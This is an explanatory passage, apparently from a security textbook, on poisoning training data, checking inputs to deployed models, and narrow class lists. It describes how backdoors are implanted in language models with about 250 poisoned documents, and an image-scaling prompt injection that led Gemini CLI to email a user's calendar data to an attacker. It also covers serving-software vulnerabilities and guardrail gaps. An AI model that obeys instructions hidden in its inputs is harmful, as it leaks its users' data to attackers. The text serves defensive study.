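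Volunteers undo most vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but many training datasets use its official snapshots, which keep whatever an article contained when it was copied. The snapshot program worked through the articles in a fixed order on published dates, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach each one, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer removed it an hour later. The researchers estimated that this method, called frontrunning, could poison 6.5 per cent of English articles. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent. Account bans and limits on editing would lower these figures in practice.

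Delaying the release of the data would prevent much of this attack. If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied the corrections that trusted moderators made in that time, it would remove 90 per cent of malicious edits, compared with 50 per cent for a five-minute wait. Attackers could still choose rarely read articles or make changes that a human reader would accept.

### Counting documents instead of percentages

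The $60 attack would matter less if larger models needed proportionally more poisoned data. Researchers used to assume they did, and typically studied attackers who controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

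The attack implants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Each poisoned document began with an ordinary passage, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A model that learns the connection between the trigger and the random tokens writes gibberish whenever the trigger appears and behaves normally otherwise.

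The team trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. It gave each size about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models received more data. It also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models. It then measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger indicated noticeably broken text.

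The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Under the older assumption that an attack needs 0.1 per cent of the training tokens, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. They taught an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed.

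Subtler behaviours than writing gibberish may require more examples. The team did not test whether backdoors planted in early training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

The poisoned share of the training data still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how this damage grows with the poisoned share, and finds that the rate depends on the model and on how long training has run. This doesn't contradict the result on backdoors, because a backdoor, unlike general damage, is a small additional thing for the model to learn.

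None of these experiments sent the poison through the filters that developers apply to web text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, did this for comment sections, where anyone can add text to a page they do not own. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4 per cent. In their own copies they replaced these comments with short planted texts. Of the planted texts, 71.9 per cent survived the step that extracts plain text from a page, and 5.5 per cent of those then survived the filters for format, language and quality. The product is

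0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

so about one attempt in 750 would reach the training data. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automatic commenting software.

That calculation combines two experiments that used different poison. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments can implant a backdoor. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf's tests, this removed gibberish and similar poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. When the team trained models of different sizes on comments that favoured one company over a rival, all of them picked up the bias. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and a model eleven times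 larger kept less than 15 per cent.

### Choosing between the defences

Contributors to a dataset can also include paid workers. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but add that researchers have studied this route less. This risk is the main reason to control labellers' access. The attachment company would give each labeller a personal account, record every change to a label, and have a second person label a random sample of the same files. It could also ignore reports from new accounts and cap the number of examples that any one employee's clicks can add to the training data.

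These controls follow from ordinary security practice, and their effect on poisoning is mostly inferred. If 250 examples are enough to poison the model, a cap of 50 per person means an attacker needs five accomplices or five stolen accounts. The cap makes the attack harder, though still possible, and gives investigators more people to trace.

| Defence | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
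|---|---|---|---|
| Schema and distribution checks | Broken scripts, impossible values, large shifts in the mix of data | A few hundred valid records in a large dataset | Staff time spent on alerts |
| Provenance and hashes | Files that someone changed after indexing; records from a source later found to be bad | Poison already present at indexing; a dishonest maintainer | Loss of harmlessly altered files, 62 per cent of live images in one dataset |
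| Access control for labellers | Strangers, stolen accounts used in bulk, changes without a named person | A trusted labeller who works slowly within the limits | Slower labelling and duplicated work |
| Holding back new sources | Short-lived edits, and abuse that people notice within days | Changes that reviewers accept as correct | Older training data |

The defences work best together because an attacker has to get past all of them at once. A company with a small budget should probably start with provenance. A team that knows where each record came from can run the distribution check separately for each source, and can remove a bad contributor's records and retrain. Without provenance, a team that finds poisoned data may have no safe option but to discard the whole dataset.

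### Poison that looks correct

Every defence in the table depends on some visible sign, such as a changed file, a strange value or an unfamiliar contributor, but some poisoned data shows no such sign. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, lists a group of attacks that leave every label correct. In one, the attacker slightly alters a correctly labelled picture so that the model's internal representation of it resembles that of a different target picture. A person who checks the label will approve it. After training, the model tends to give the target the altered picture's label.

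Automatic detectors also tend to miss poisoned text that reads normally. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones and tested three programs that look for unusual text. The poisoned examples were well-written questions and answers on the right subject. In most configurations the detectors found none of them, even though they were set to flag as many examples as were actually poisoned. Even the best one missed most of them.

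Testing a suspicious data source on its own may miss effects that appear only when it is mixed with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model always to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When the researchers fine-tuned a second copy of the model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 number lists written for other users without the instruction to the training data, the resulting model gave German answers to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

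The proposed explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training on those lists alone does not link the hidden trait to the name. The clean lists supply the contrast needed to form that link. A company that quarantines a new source, trains a trial model on it and finds nothing wrong could therefore create the backdoor itself when it merges the source with its own data. The attack needs more access than a few web comments, because thousands of examples were poisoned and the same original model had to write the lists and be trained on them. But in another experiment 600 poisoned examples were enough, and no model wrote their answers, which were 208 genuine but outdated bird names from an old book.

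Adversarial training does not detect poisoned records, because it treats every label as correct and so reinforces the false ones. It might weaken a backdoor by chance if the trigger fits within the perturbation limit ε and the search finds it on clean inputs, but it still would not identify the poisoned records. This conclusion follows from the method's design, not from experiments.

Some researchers test the finished model instead of searching its training data for poisoned records. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) calls such searches costly and impractical for large datasets. It tests summarisation models by slightly changing the opening sentences of the documents they are given. Poisoned models rely too heavily on text in particular positions, so their summaries get much worse, while those of clean models change little. Such a test works only if the poison has a general effect like this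 on the model's behaviour. A backdoor has no visible effect until someone supplies the trigger, so ordinary evaluations can miss it, as Souly and colleagues note.

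## Checking inputs to a deployed model

A company can train a model on clean data and still let anyone with an email address send it any input once it is deployed. Input sanitisation means rejecting or cleaning invalid inputs before the deployed model processes them. It uses less information than data validation, which can compare thousands of records, because it must check each input while the sender waits.

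### One photograph, from upload to payment

Suppose the attachment company adds a service for its accounts department. Suppliers email photographs of invoices, and a program reads the amount and prepares a payment.

The server first parses the file, reading its header to learn the format, width and height. The sender controls that header, and relying on a false size in it can cause a buffer overflow like the one Code Red exploited.

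A decoder then turns the compressed bytes into a grid of pixels. Decoders are complex programs, and a malformed file can trigger a bug that lets the attacker run commands on the server before the model receives any input.

Next, the program shrinks the photograph to the size the model accepts. For text, the equivalent step is tokenising, which splits a message into words or parts of words. Either step can give the model something different from what a person would see on screen.

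When the model runs its calculations, extreme values can produce NaN ("not a number"), which computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. The NaN spreads through every later calculation that uses it. A photograph of a cat causes no error, and the model may still read an amount from it.

Finally, ordinary code acts on the output. Suppose it holds a payment if the fraud score is above 0.8. If the score is NaN, the payment goes through, because "NaN is greater than 0.8" is false in standard computer arithmetic. If the rule were instead to pay only when the score is 0.8 or less, the NaN would stop the payment.

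In *Green Lighting ML*, a short workshop paper, Gupta and Galinkin (2020) observed that very few model interfaces checked anything about an input beyond its dimensions, but they gave no count. Newer evidence comes from individual cases, and in one of them even the check on dimensions was incomplete. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62372* (2025) describes a flaw in vLLM, an open-source program that runs language models on a server. Users could crash vLLM by sending image data, already converted to numbers, that had the right number of dimensions but the wrong size along one of them. The flaw had existed since vLLM first accepted image data in that form.

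### Bugs in parsers and numerical libraries

Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Summoning Demons*, searched for bugs of this kind with a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of altered inputs to other software and records any crashes. A face detector that misses a face does not crash, so the team added a line of code that crashed the program whenever the detector found no face. After 10.1 million alterations, the fuzzer produced a photograph that Google Photos displayed correctly but OpenCV, a computer-vision library, decoded wrongly. OpenCV's detector then found no face. The attack works on the first attempt and does not depend on the model, so adversarial training would not stop it.

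The researchers found seven bugs in four pieces of software and could exploit six of them. One was in Malheur, a program that groups malware by family. A corrupted archive could make Malheur overwrite the data it held in memory about other files, so an attacker could change how it grouped files the attacker had never touched. An ordinary adversarial example changes only the result for that one input. However, the researchers switched off address randomisation, a standard protection that places data at unpredictable locations in memory.

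Another bug affected the machine-learning library scikit-learn when it converted very large whole numbers to floating-point format. The usual 64-bit version of that format cannot distinguish 9,007,199,254,740,992 from the next whole number. In the team's test, this loss of precision drastically changed a regression model's coefficients and made its predictions wrong.

Three of these bugs, which let an attacker run code or crash a program, received CVE numbers (public identifiers for known vulnerabilities). Bugs that only caused wrong predictions or groupings received none, and software maintainers marked many of them "won't fix". Yet an attacker may prefer a wrong answer to a crash, because a crash prompts someone to investigate.

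Stevens and colleagues tested PIL, a Python imaging library, as a possible filter by opening each picture with it before OpenCV received the picture. PIL rejected all but 7 of 3,197 pictures that crashed OpenCV. (The paper gives the failure rate as 0.0022 per cent, but 7 out of 3,197 is 0.22 per cent.) The photographs with undetected faces passed the filter because they were correctly formatted files.

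PIL was also involved in a more recent vulnerability. According to an entry that the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) received in February 2026, when a user sent vLLM an invalid image, PIL rejected it with an error, and vLLM returned the error message to the user. The message contained a memory address, which reduced the guesses needed to defeat address randomisation from 4 billion to about 8. The attacker could then exploit an overflow in a video decoder to run commands on the server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) adds that a default installation of vLLM did not require users to authenticate.

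Numerical libraries can also drop checks. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) concerns sparse tensors, tables that store only their non-zero entries and the position of each. A false position can point outside the table. PyTorch, which vLLM used to load these tables, stopped checking sparse tensors by default in version 2.8.0, and vLLM did not validate them sufficiently itself. A user could send a table that made the vLLM server write outside the memory set aside for it.

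Such bugs do not seem especially hard to find. In *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025), an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits describes finding two during a training exercise in the first month of the job. Both were in Triton, NVIDIA's program for serving models, and attackers could reach them over a network. Ventuzelo's *Breaking AI Inference Systems* (2025) reports seven vulnerabilities in Ollama, another such program, from an audit that lasted a few months. These people were all looking for bugs, so their results don't show how often criminals use them.

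### Pictures that change when they shrink

Image scaling can mislead a system even if its code has no bugs. Suppose a program shrinks a row of eight pixels to two by keeping the third pixel of every four. If an attacker takes a white row and blackens only the two pixels that the program will keep, the shrunken row will be entirely black.

| Row | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Uploaded picture | 255, 255, 0, 255, 255, 255, 0, 255 |
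| Shrunk by keeping the third pixel of every four | 0, 0 |
| Shrunk by averaging every four | 191, 191 |

A person looking at the upload sees a mostly white row, while the model receives a black one. The effect is stronger in two dimensions. If the program reduces a photograph from 2,240 pixels on each side to 224, it keeps only one pixel in a hundred, and the attacker can hide an entire second picture in those pixels.

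*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the image-scaling attack and a way to generate the attack pictures automatically. *Decamouflage* (2020) illustrates the attack with a picture of a sheep that becomes a picture of a wolf when a program shrinks it. A robust model offers no protection, because it receives the shrunken picture and correctly recognises a wolf.

Researchers soon proposed remedies. Averaging, also called area scaling, gives every pixel equal weight, so an attacker who wants a black result must blacken the whole row, which a person would notice. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that antialiasing, which smooths a picture as the program shrinks it, eliminated the form of the attack studied there and reduced performance by only a couple of per cent. In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), Quiring, Klein and colleagues claimed a defence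 against all variants and tested it against attackers who adapted to it. Konrad Rieck, a member of that group, said in a TU Braunschweig press release (2020) that nobody had yet reported a real attack.

The problem recurred in assistants that accept pictures and can act for their users. In Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the hidden picture contains written instructions. The researchers uploaded a harmless-looking image to Gemini CLI, a command-line program for Google's Gemini models. When the program shrank the image, the instructions became legible to the model, which followed them and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. Similar images worked on other products, including Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark. Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, kept showing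 the user the original picture.

The theft from the calendar also depended on a default configuration that approved every action without asking the user. The researchers had used it to connect Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that links applications. They also had to send test patterns, such as checkerboards, to work out which scaling method each product used. This was a demonstration by specialists, but it worked on products that people were using.

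It also casts some doubt on the remedies from 2020. Trail of Bits attacked bicubic scaling, which calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones but gives some much more weight than others. The company advises against relying on whichever scaling method seems least vulnerable. But its article demonstrates no attack on plain averaging, so a team that has to shrink pictures still has good reason to prefer averaging.

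### When one model feeds another

Many products pass an input through several models. In the invoice service, one model might crop the photograph to the invoice, and another might read the amount. If someone sends a photograph of a patterned tablecloth, the cropping model may select part of the pattern, especially if its designers gave it no way to output "no invoice". The reading model then looks for digits in the pattern, and the payment code receives a number that looks like a real invoice amount.

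Suppose the reading model was 99 per cent accurate in tests on correctly cropped invoices. That figure would not apply if an earlier model passed it an image of a tablecloth. This is why improving each model separately did not remove the errors between them in the deployed systems that Evtimov and colleagues studied. They add that if an attacker designed the input, the failure can compromise the whole system. Even an input that is merely unusual can help an attacker, because the odd behaviour of the later models exposes information about how the system works.

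### What to check and where

The easiest defence is to accept only the formats that the service needs. If suppliers send JPEG photographs, the server can refuse videos and archives, so attackers can no longer reach the decoders for those formats. The server can also limit an image's width and height, check that the declared dimensions match the actual data, and reject any table of numbers that has the wrong shape or contains NaN. These rules are exact and take little computation. Their main drawback is that some honest suppliers must convert and resend their files.

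The checking code has to open hostile files, so it needs protection too. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that after Microsoft's red team attacked a video product through an outdated copy of FFmpeg, the product's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without access to network resources. An attacker who exploits another bug in it should then gain much less. To avoid a leak like the one in vLLM, developers can also send a plain refusal when an input is rejected and keep the details in an internal log.

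The team should also run its checks after the last change to the input, on the same copy that goes to the model. The photographs with undetected faces passed a check that used PIL because PIL decoded them differently from OpenCV, and a person approves a picture that hides a scaling attack because the screen shows the original. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them and, where a program must change a picture, showing the user the result. A preview would do little for the invoice service because nobody looks at each photograph as it arrives, so the company would have to rely on averaging or on a program that detects the attack. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) reliably detected attacks that replaced the whole picture, even when the attacker knew about the detector.

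If any check fails, processing should stop, and a person can deal with the file. In the tablecloth case, the cropping model could output a confidence score, and the program could withhold any crop with a low score. Evtimov and colleagues also suggest using several models to check one another's results. For instance, a third model could read the invoice total independently, and the program could hold the payment if the two amounts differ.

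The server can also block senders after repeated failures. The winners of the phishing contest needed 320 queries, so a limit of ten per account would have forced them to use 32 accounts. This is a small obstacle for a criminal who can open accounts for free, and the company needs good records to recognise one person behind many accounts. The limit might also lock out a supplier with a faulty scanner.

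### Inputs with no clear definition of validity

Exact rules work for file headers and tables of numbers, but nobody can write one that separates a genuine invoice from a convincing fake. Evtimov and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. A car should ignore a projected stop sign, and a voice-controlled system should reject a recording of its owner, but both resemble valid inputs. In the systems the researchers examined, the methods for rejecting invalid inputs were less robust and more improvised than the models they protected.

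A team can train a second model to filter out invalid inputs, but examples of invalid inputs are scarce. Evtimov and colleagues compare a benchmark for detecting fake recordings, which had 18,000 utterances, with one for transcribing speech, which had more than 65,000. The filter may also be vulnerable to adversarial examples, and in 2020 the group considered it an open question whether one input could fool both models.

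The protection an input filter adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the main model. Suppose each misses one attack in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one attack in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through and the filter adds no protection.

Filters also reject valid inputs. If 100 of the company's 100,000 daily attachments are attacks, a filter that catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will stop 90 attacks and 999 harmless files every day. About eleven of every twelve files it stops will be harmless.

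The objection therefore holds for checking what an input means, but not for checking its form. The flaws in vLLM and the archive bug in Malheur involved malformed data, which a program can reject without understanding what a picture shows. For free text and pictures, a learned filter can make attacks harder, but the company should plan for some to succeed. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output.

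The remaining protection is to limit what the code that runs after the model may do. Trail of Bits considers this the strongest defence against hidden instructions and argues that text in a picture should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. In the invoice service, an employee would approve payments before the money left. An employee who had to approve every payment would probably soon do so without reading, so it makes sense to require approval only for unusual ones, such as the first payment to a new bank account.

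## Classes defined too narrowly

The cropping model that selected part of a tablecloth had no way to output "no invoice". Engineers call such a model a closed-set classifier, because it must assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes. The team chooses the list when it sets the model's requirements, and labellers then sort the training records into those classes. When a record fits no class, a labeller may pick the nearest one or discard the record, and either way the training data contain no examples labelled as outside the list. The test data usually come from the same labellers, so the measured accuracy does not cover such inputs. An attacker who finds a kind of input that the team left out may not need to disguise it.

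### Outputs that always add up to one

Most neural classifiers end with a function called softmax. The network first gives each class a score z, which can be any number, and softmax turns the scores into figures that look like probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here pᵢ is the output for class i, and n is the number of classes. The n outputs share a denominator equal to the sum of their numerators, so they always sum to one.

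Suppose a driving system has three classes and gives an object in the road the scores below.

| Class | Score z | exp(z) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2.0 | 7.39 | 79 per cent |
| Bicycle | 0.5 | 1.65 | 18 per cent |
| Pedestrian | −1.0 | 0.37 | 4 per cent |

The outputs appear to total 101 per cent because of rounding. If the object is a wardrobe that fell off a lorry, the system still has to divide 100 per cent among the three classes. The 79 per cent therefore means that "car" fits better than "bicycle" or "pedestrian", not that the object is probably a car.

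Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, which can be a useful warning. If every score were 10 lower, at −8.0, −9.5 and −11.0, one might suspect that none of the listed classes fits. But the outputs would still be 79, 18 and 4 per cent, because the factor exp(−10) appears in every term and cancels.

The output for a class can rise as an object becomes less like the training data. In a linear model, where each score is a weighted sum of the object's features, doubling every feature doubles every score. The scores become 4.0, 1.0 and −2.0, and the output for "car" rises to 95 per cent, although the object may then be further from any car in the training data.

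Adversarial training does not fix this flaw, because it adds altered cars, bicycles and pedestrians but no new class. The model still has three outputs that sum to one, and the wardrobe is far outside the limit ε around any training example.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash was a safety failure rather than an attack, but it is useful to people who defend systems because investigators published the software's classifications almost second by second.

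The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was normally to drive along that lane. An object classified as "other" was given no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and disregarded it unless it was directly in the way.

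The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could predict that one would walk across the road only from observed movement, and only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's tracking history and started again.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
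| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's path |

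The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It detected her from about 350 feet (107 metres) away, but did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding her required harder braking than the design allowed. The software also held off braking for another second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms. The vehicle was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

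This list of classes included one for unknown objects, but the code that used the list had a weakness: it treated unknown objects as stationary.

Uber's test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from junctions. Uber trained operators to expect this but did not account for it in the rules for predicting paths.

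The NTSB also documented failures unrelated to classes. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each vehicle, and it had disabled Volvo's emergency braking during tests. If these protections had worked, better classes might have been unnecessary.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and removed the one-second delay. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said it replayed the sensor data through the new version, which classified the woman correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran this simulation itself. The new version also included other improvements, so the result does not show how much the retained history contributed.

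### Real objects and pictures of them

A list of classes can include every relevant object and still lack an important distinction, such as that between a real object and an image of one. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed this in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), a study of driver-assistance systems made by Tesla and Mobileye. They inserted a picture of a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. Tesla's system also braked for an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road, and Mobileye's issued a false notification about a projected sign. The equipment cost a few hundred dollars, and the attack required no knowledge of machine learning.

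Nobody had trained the detectors to tell real objects from fake ones. Nassi and colleagues stress that this is not a coding error that one more rule could fix. Evtimov and colleagues found the same gap in the large labelled datasets that researchers share for object recognition, none of which labels printed or projected objects separately from real ones. If a labeller marks a poster of a stop sign as "stop sign", the model learns to do the same, which is correct according to its labels.

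Adversarial training might make the problem slightly worse, because it teaches a model to recognise slightly distorted pictures of stop signs, and a projected stop sign is such a picture.

Nassi and colleagues believe that Tesla's system brakes for projections because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which it reacts to an obstacle seen by the camera even if radar doesn't detect it. Uber made the opposite choice and delayed braking to avoid false alarms. Tesla's policy protects real pedestrians better, but it also gives an attacker a way to stop the car. Neither company could avoid both errors by adjusting how readily the car brakes, because the cars lacked information about whether the object was real.

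Nassi and colleagues propose a remedy that supplies that information. Four small neural networks examine a detected object's reflected light, context, surface and depth, and the system combines their results. In tests, it caught 99.4 per cent of the fakes and rejected no real objects.

Even so, a test on 3,000 real objects could miss an error rate of about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a car that passed 200 signs a day would ignore a real one every five days on average. For most drivers, this would be worse than the small risk of a malicious billboard.

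Timing can also help reveal an attack. Evtimov and colleagues noticed that a model's answers vary a lot from frame to frame when an adversarial object is placed in front of a video camera, and they suggest treating this inconsistency as a possible sign of attack. Uber's software produced a similar signal in Tempe, where it kept changing the object's class, but it discarded the signal. A system could also wait until an object has been visible for half a second before reacting. This would defeat the sign shown for 125 milliseconds but not a projector left running, and a car at 45 miles per hour would travel another 10 metres before it began to brake for a real child.

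Teams can also retrain the model on examples of projected objects. Evtimov and colleagues say this often works against those examples, but they expect attackers to keep devising new attacks.

### Seventeen concepts in an image filter

Safety filters also have lists of classes, and content that should be blocked can get through if it isn't on the list. Stable Diffusion, a program released in 2022 that generates images from text, came with a filter meant to block explicit pictures. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) examines the filter in version 1.4. The filter converts each generated image into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its content) and compares it with the vectors of 17 forbidden concepts. If the image's vector is closer to any of these than a set threshold, the program blacks out the image.

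Stable Diffusion's developers published the filter's 17 vectors without saying what they stood for, so companies that built products on the model could not check what the filter covered. Rando and colleagues found that all 17 concepts were sexual and that the filter did not block images of violence or gore. A special rule for pictures of children only lowered the thresholds for the same 17 concepts, so violent images of children also passed.

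Unlike softmax, this filter can classify an image as matching nothing on its list. But it then treats the image as safe, much as Uber's software treated an unknown object as stationary. Violence was not on the list, so users could get violent pictures by asking for them.

The filter was also too strict in places. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 images, none of them sexually explicit. It blocked no images when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, or an unnamed man or woman. Adjusting the thresholds could not have solved both problems, because looser ones would have let more sexual images through, and stricter ones would have blocked more swimsuit photographs without enabling the filter to recognize violence.

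According to Rando and colleagues, the developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the concepts to spare users explicit material. The case is four years old, but filters for language models have similar gaps.

### Language-model filters outside their categories

Companies often use a separate classifier, called a guardrail or guard model, to check what users ask a language model and what it answers. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails in *Poly-Guard*. They collected more than 150 policy documents from regulators, companies and professional bodies, extracted over 400 categories of risk, and had language models write more than 100,000 harmful and harmless examples. The table gives the recall of five guardrails, the percentage of harmful examples each one caught. GDPR is the European Union's data protection law.

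| Guardrail | Cybersecurity | Finance | Law | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 90.0 | 86.0 | 74.3 | 87.8 |
| LlamaGuard 2 (Meta) | 86.2 | 82.8 | 86.6 | 60.2 |
| LlamaGuard 4 (Meta) | 75.9 | 60.6 | 65.8 | 3.4 |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Text moderation service (OpenAI) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A guardrail can have a low figure because it was tested on content it was not designed to detect. For example, a service designed to detect hate speech and violence is not built to recognise insider trading. The vulnerability appears when a bank uses that service to screen a financial assistant and assumes that anything it doesn't flag is safe.

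LlamaGuard 4 caught three-quarters of the harmful cybersecurity examples but only about 3 per cent of those that violated the GDPR. LlamaGuard 2 had caught 60 per cent of the GDPR examples. A company can therefore lose coverage when it upgrades its guardrail, so it should repeat its tests after upgrading.

High recall can also mislead. LlamaGuard 2 has the highest recall for law in the table, at 86.6 per cent, but its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged examples that are harmful), is only 62.2. If half the examples are harmless, as the test's balanced design suggests, a program that flags everything would get an F1 score of 66.7. On the same assumption, LlamaGuard 2 must have flagged about 92 per cent of the harmless legal examples, compared with about 11 per cent for Granite Guardian, so it hardly distinguished harmful legal requests from harmless ones.

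These results warrant caution for two reasons. Language models wrote the examples, which may differ from what real users type, and some of the researchers are affiliated with Virtue AI, a company that sells protection for AI systems.

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) offers evidence that a missing category sometimes does little damage. The researchers removed four risk topics from a guardrail's training data and tested it on them. On three of the topics, it did about as well as a version trained on the full data. On the fourth, copyright violations, its accuracy fell to 62.2 per cent. The researchers conclude that the guardrail learns general signs of unsafe behaviour and does not need examples of every topic.

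That explanation might also account for the exception, since a request for the full text of a novel contains nothing that sounds dangerous. Many of the harms in Kang's finance, law and GDPR tests also resemble ordinary office work. The most important gaps are therefore probably harms that look nothing like the listed ones. The experiment may also overstate how well the guardrail works, because the training and test examples came from the same dataset and could share a style.

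### An "other" class and a confidence threshold

One fix is to give the driving system a fourth class, "other". If the wardrobe scored 3.0 for this class, the output for "other" would be 68 per cent and the output for "car" would fall to 25 per cent. But the team has to train the class on examples, and it can only collect objects that somebody thought of. A model that has learned "other" from wardrobes and mattresses may still classify a kangaroo as a pedestrian. The code that receives the classification also has to respond cautiously to "other", such as by slowing down, or the class will be of little use, as it was in Tempe.

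A reject option needs no examples of unknown objects. The system accepts an answer only if the highest output p reaches a threshold, and otherwise slows down, refuses or calls a person. Suppose a wrong answer costs cₑ and a rejection costs cᵣ. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of cₑ(1 − p), so rejecting it is cheaper when

cₑ(1 − p) > cᵣ, which means p < 1 − cᵣ/cₑ

If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as a rejection, the threshold is 95 per cent. The system would then reject the wardrobe, whose output is 79 per cent, but accept the object with doubled features, whose output is just over 95 per cent.

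A threshold on the softmax output p is unreliable for objects that belong to none of the listed classes, because it treats p as the probability that the answer is correct. For these objects, that probability is zero whatever softmax produces. The threshold works well for doubtful members of the listed classes, such as a car in fog. An attacker can also search for unlisted inputs that get a high output.

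Raising the threshold catches more unknown inputs but rejects more valid ones. Suppose the invoice service receives 10,000 photographs a day, of which 100 do not show an invoice. The error rates in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Real invoices rejected | Other pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 99 (1 per cent) | 70 |
| 80 per cent | 495 (5 per cent) | 40 |
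| 95 per cent | 1,485 (15 per cent) | 15 |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 80 per cent stops another 30 pictures but also rejects 396 more invoices, or about 13 for each picture stopped. Raising it from 80 to 95 per cent stops another 25 pictures and rejects about 40 more invoices for each. If employees have to check every rejection, they soon have 1,500 photographs a day to look at, and an attacker can increase that number by sending thousands of doubtful ones.

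### Open-space risk

Scheirer and colleagues addressed the underlying problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). Open-set recognition means classifying inputs from the listed classes while rejecting those that belong to none of them. They observed that an ordinary classifier divides up all possible inputs, including enormous regions where it has no training data, and they defined a measure of how much of this "open space" a class claims:

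R = ∫ over O of f(x) dx / ∫ over S of f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 if the classifier assigns the input x to the class and 0 if it does not. O is the open space, far from any training example of the class, and S is a large region that contains both O and the training examples. The open-space risk R is therefore the fraction of the space assigned to the class that lies in O.

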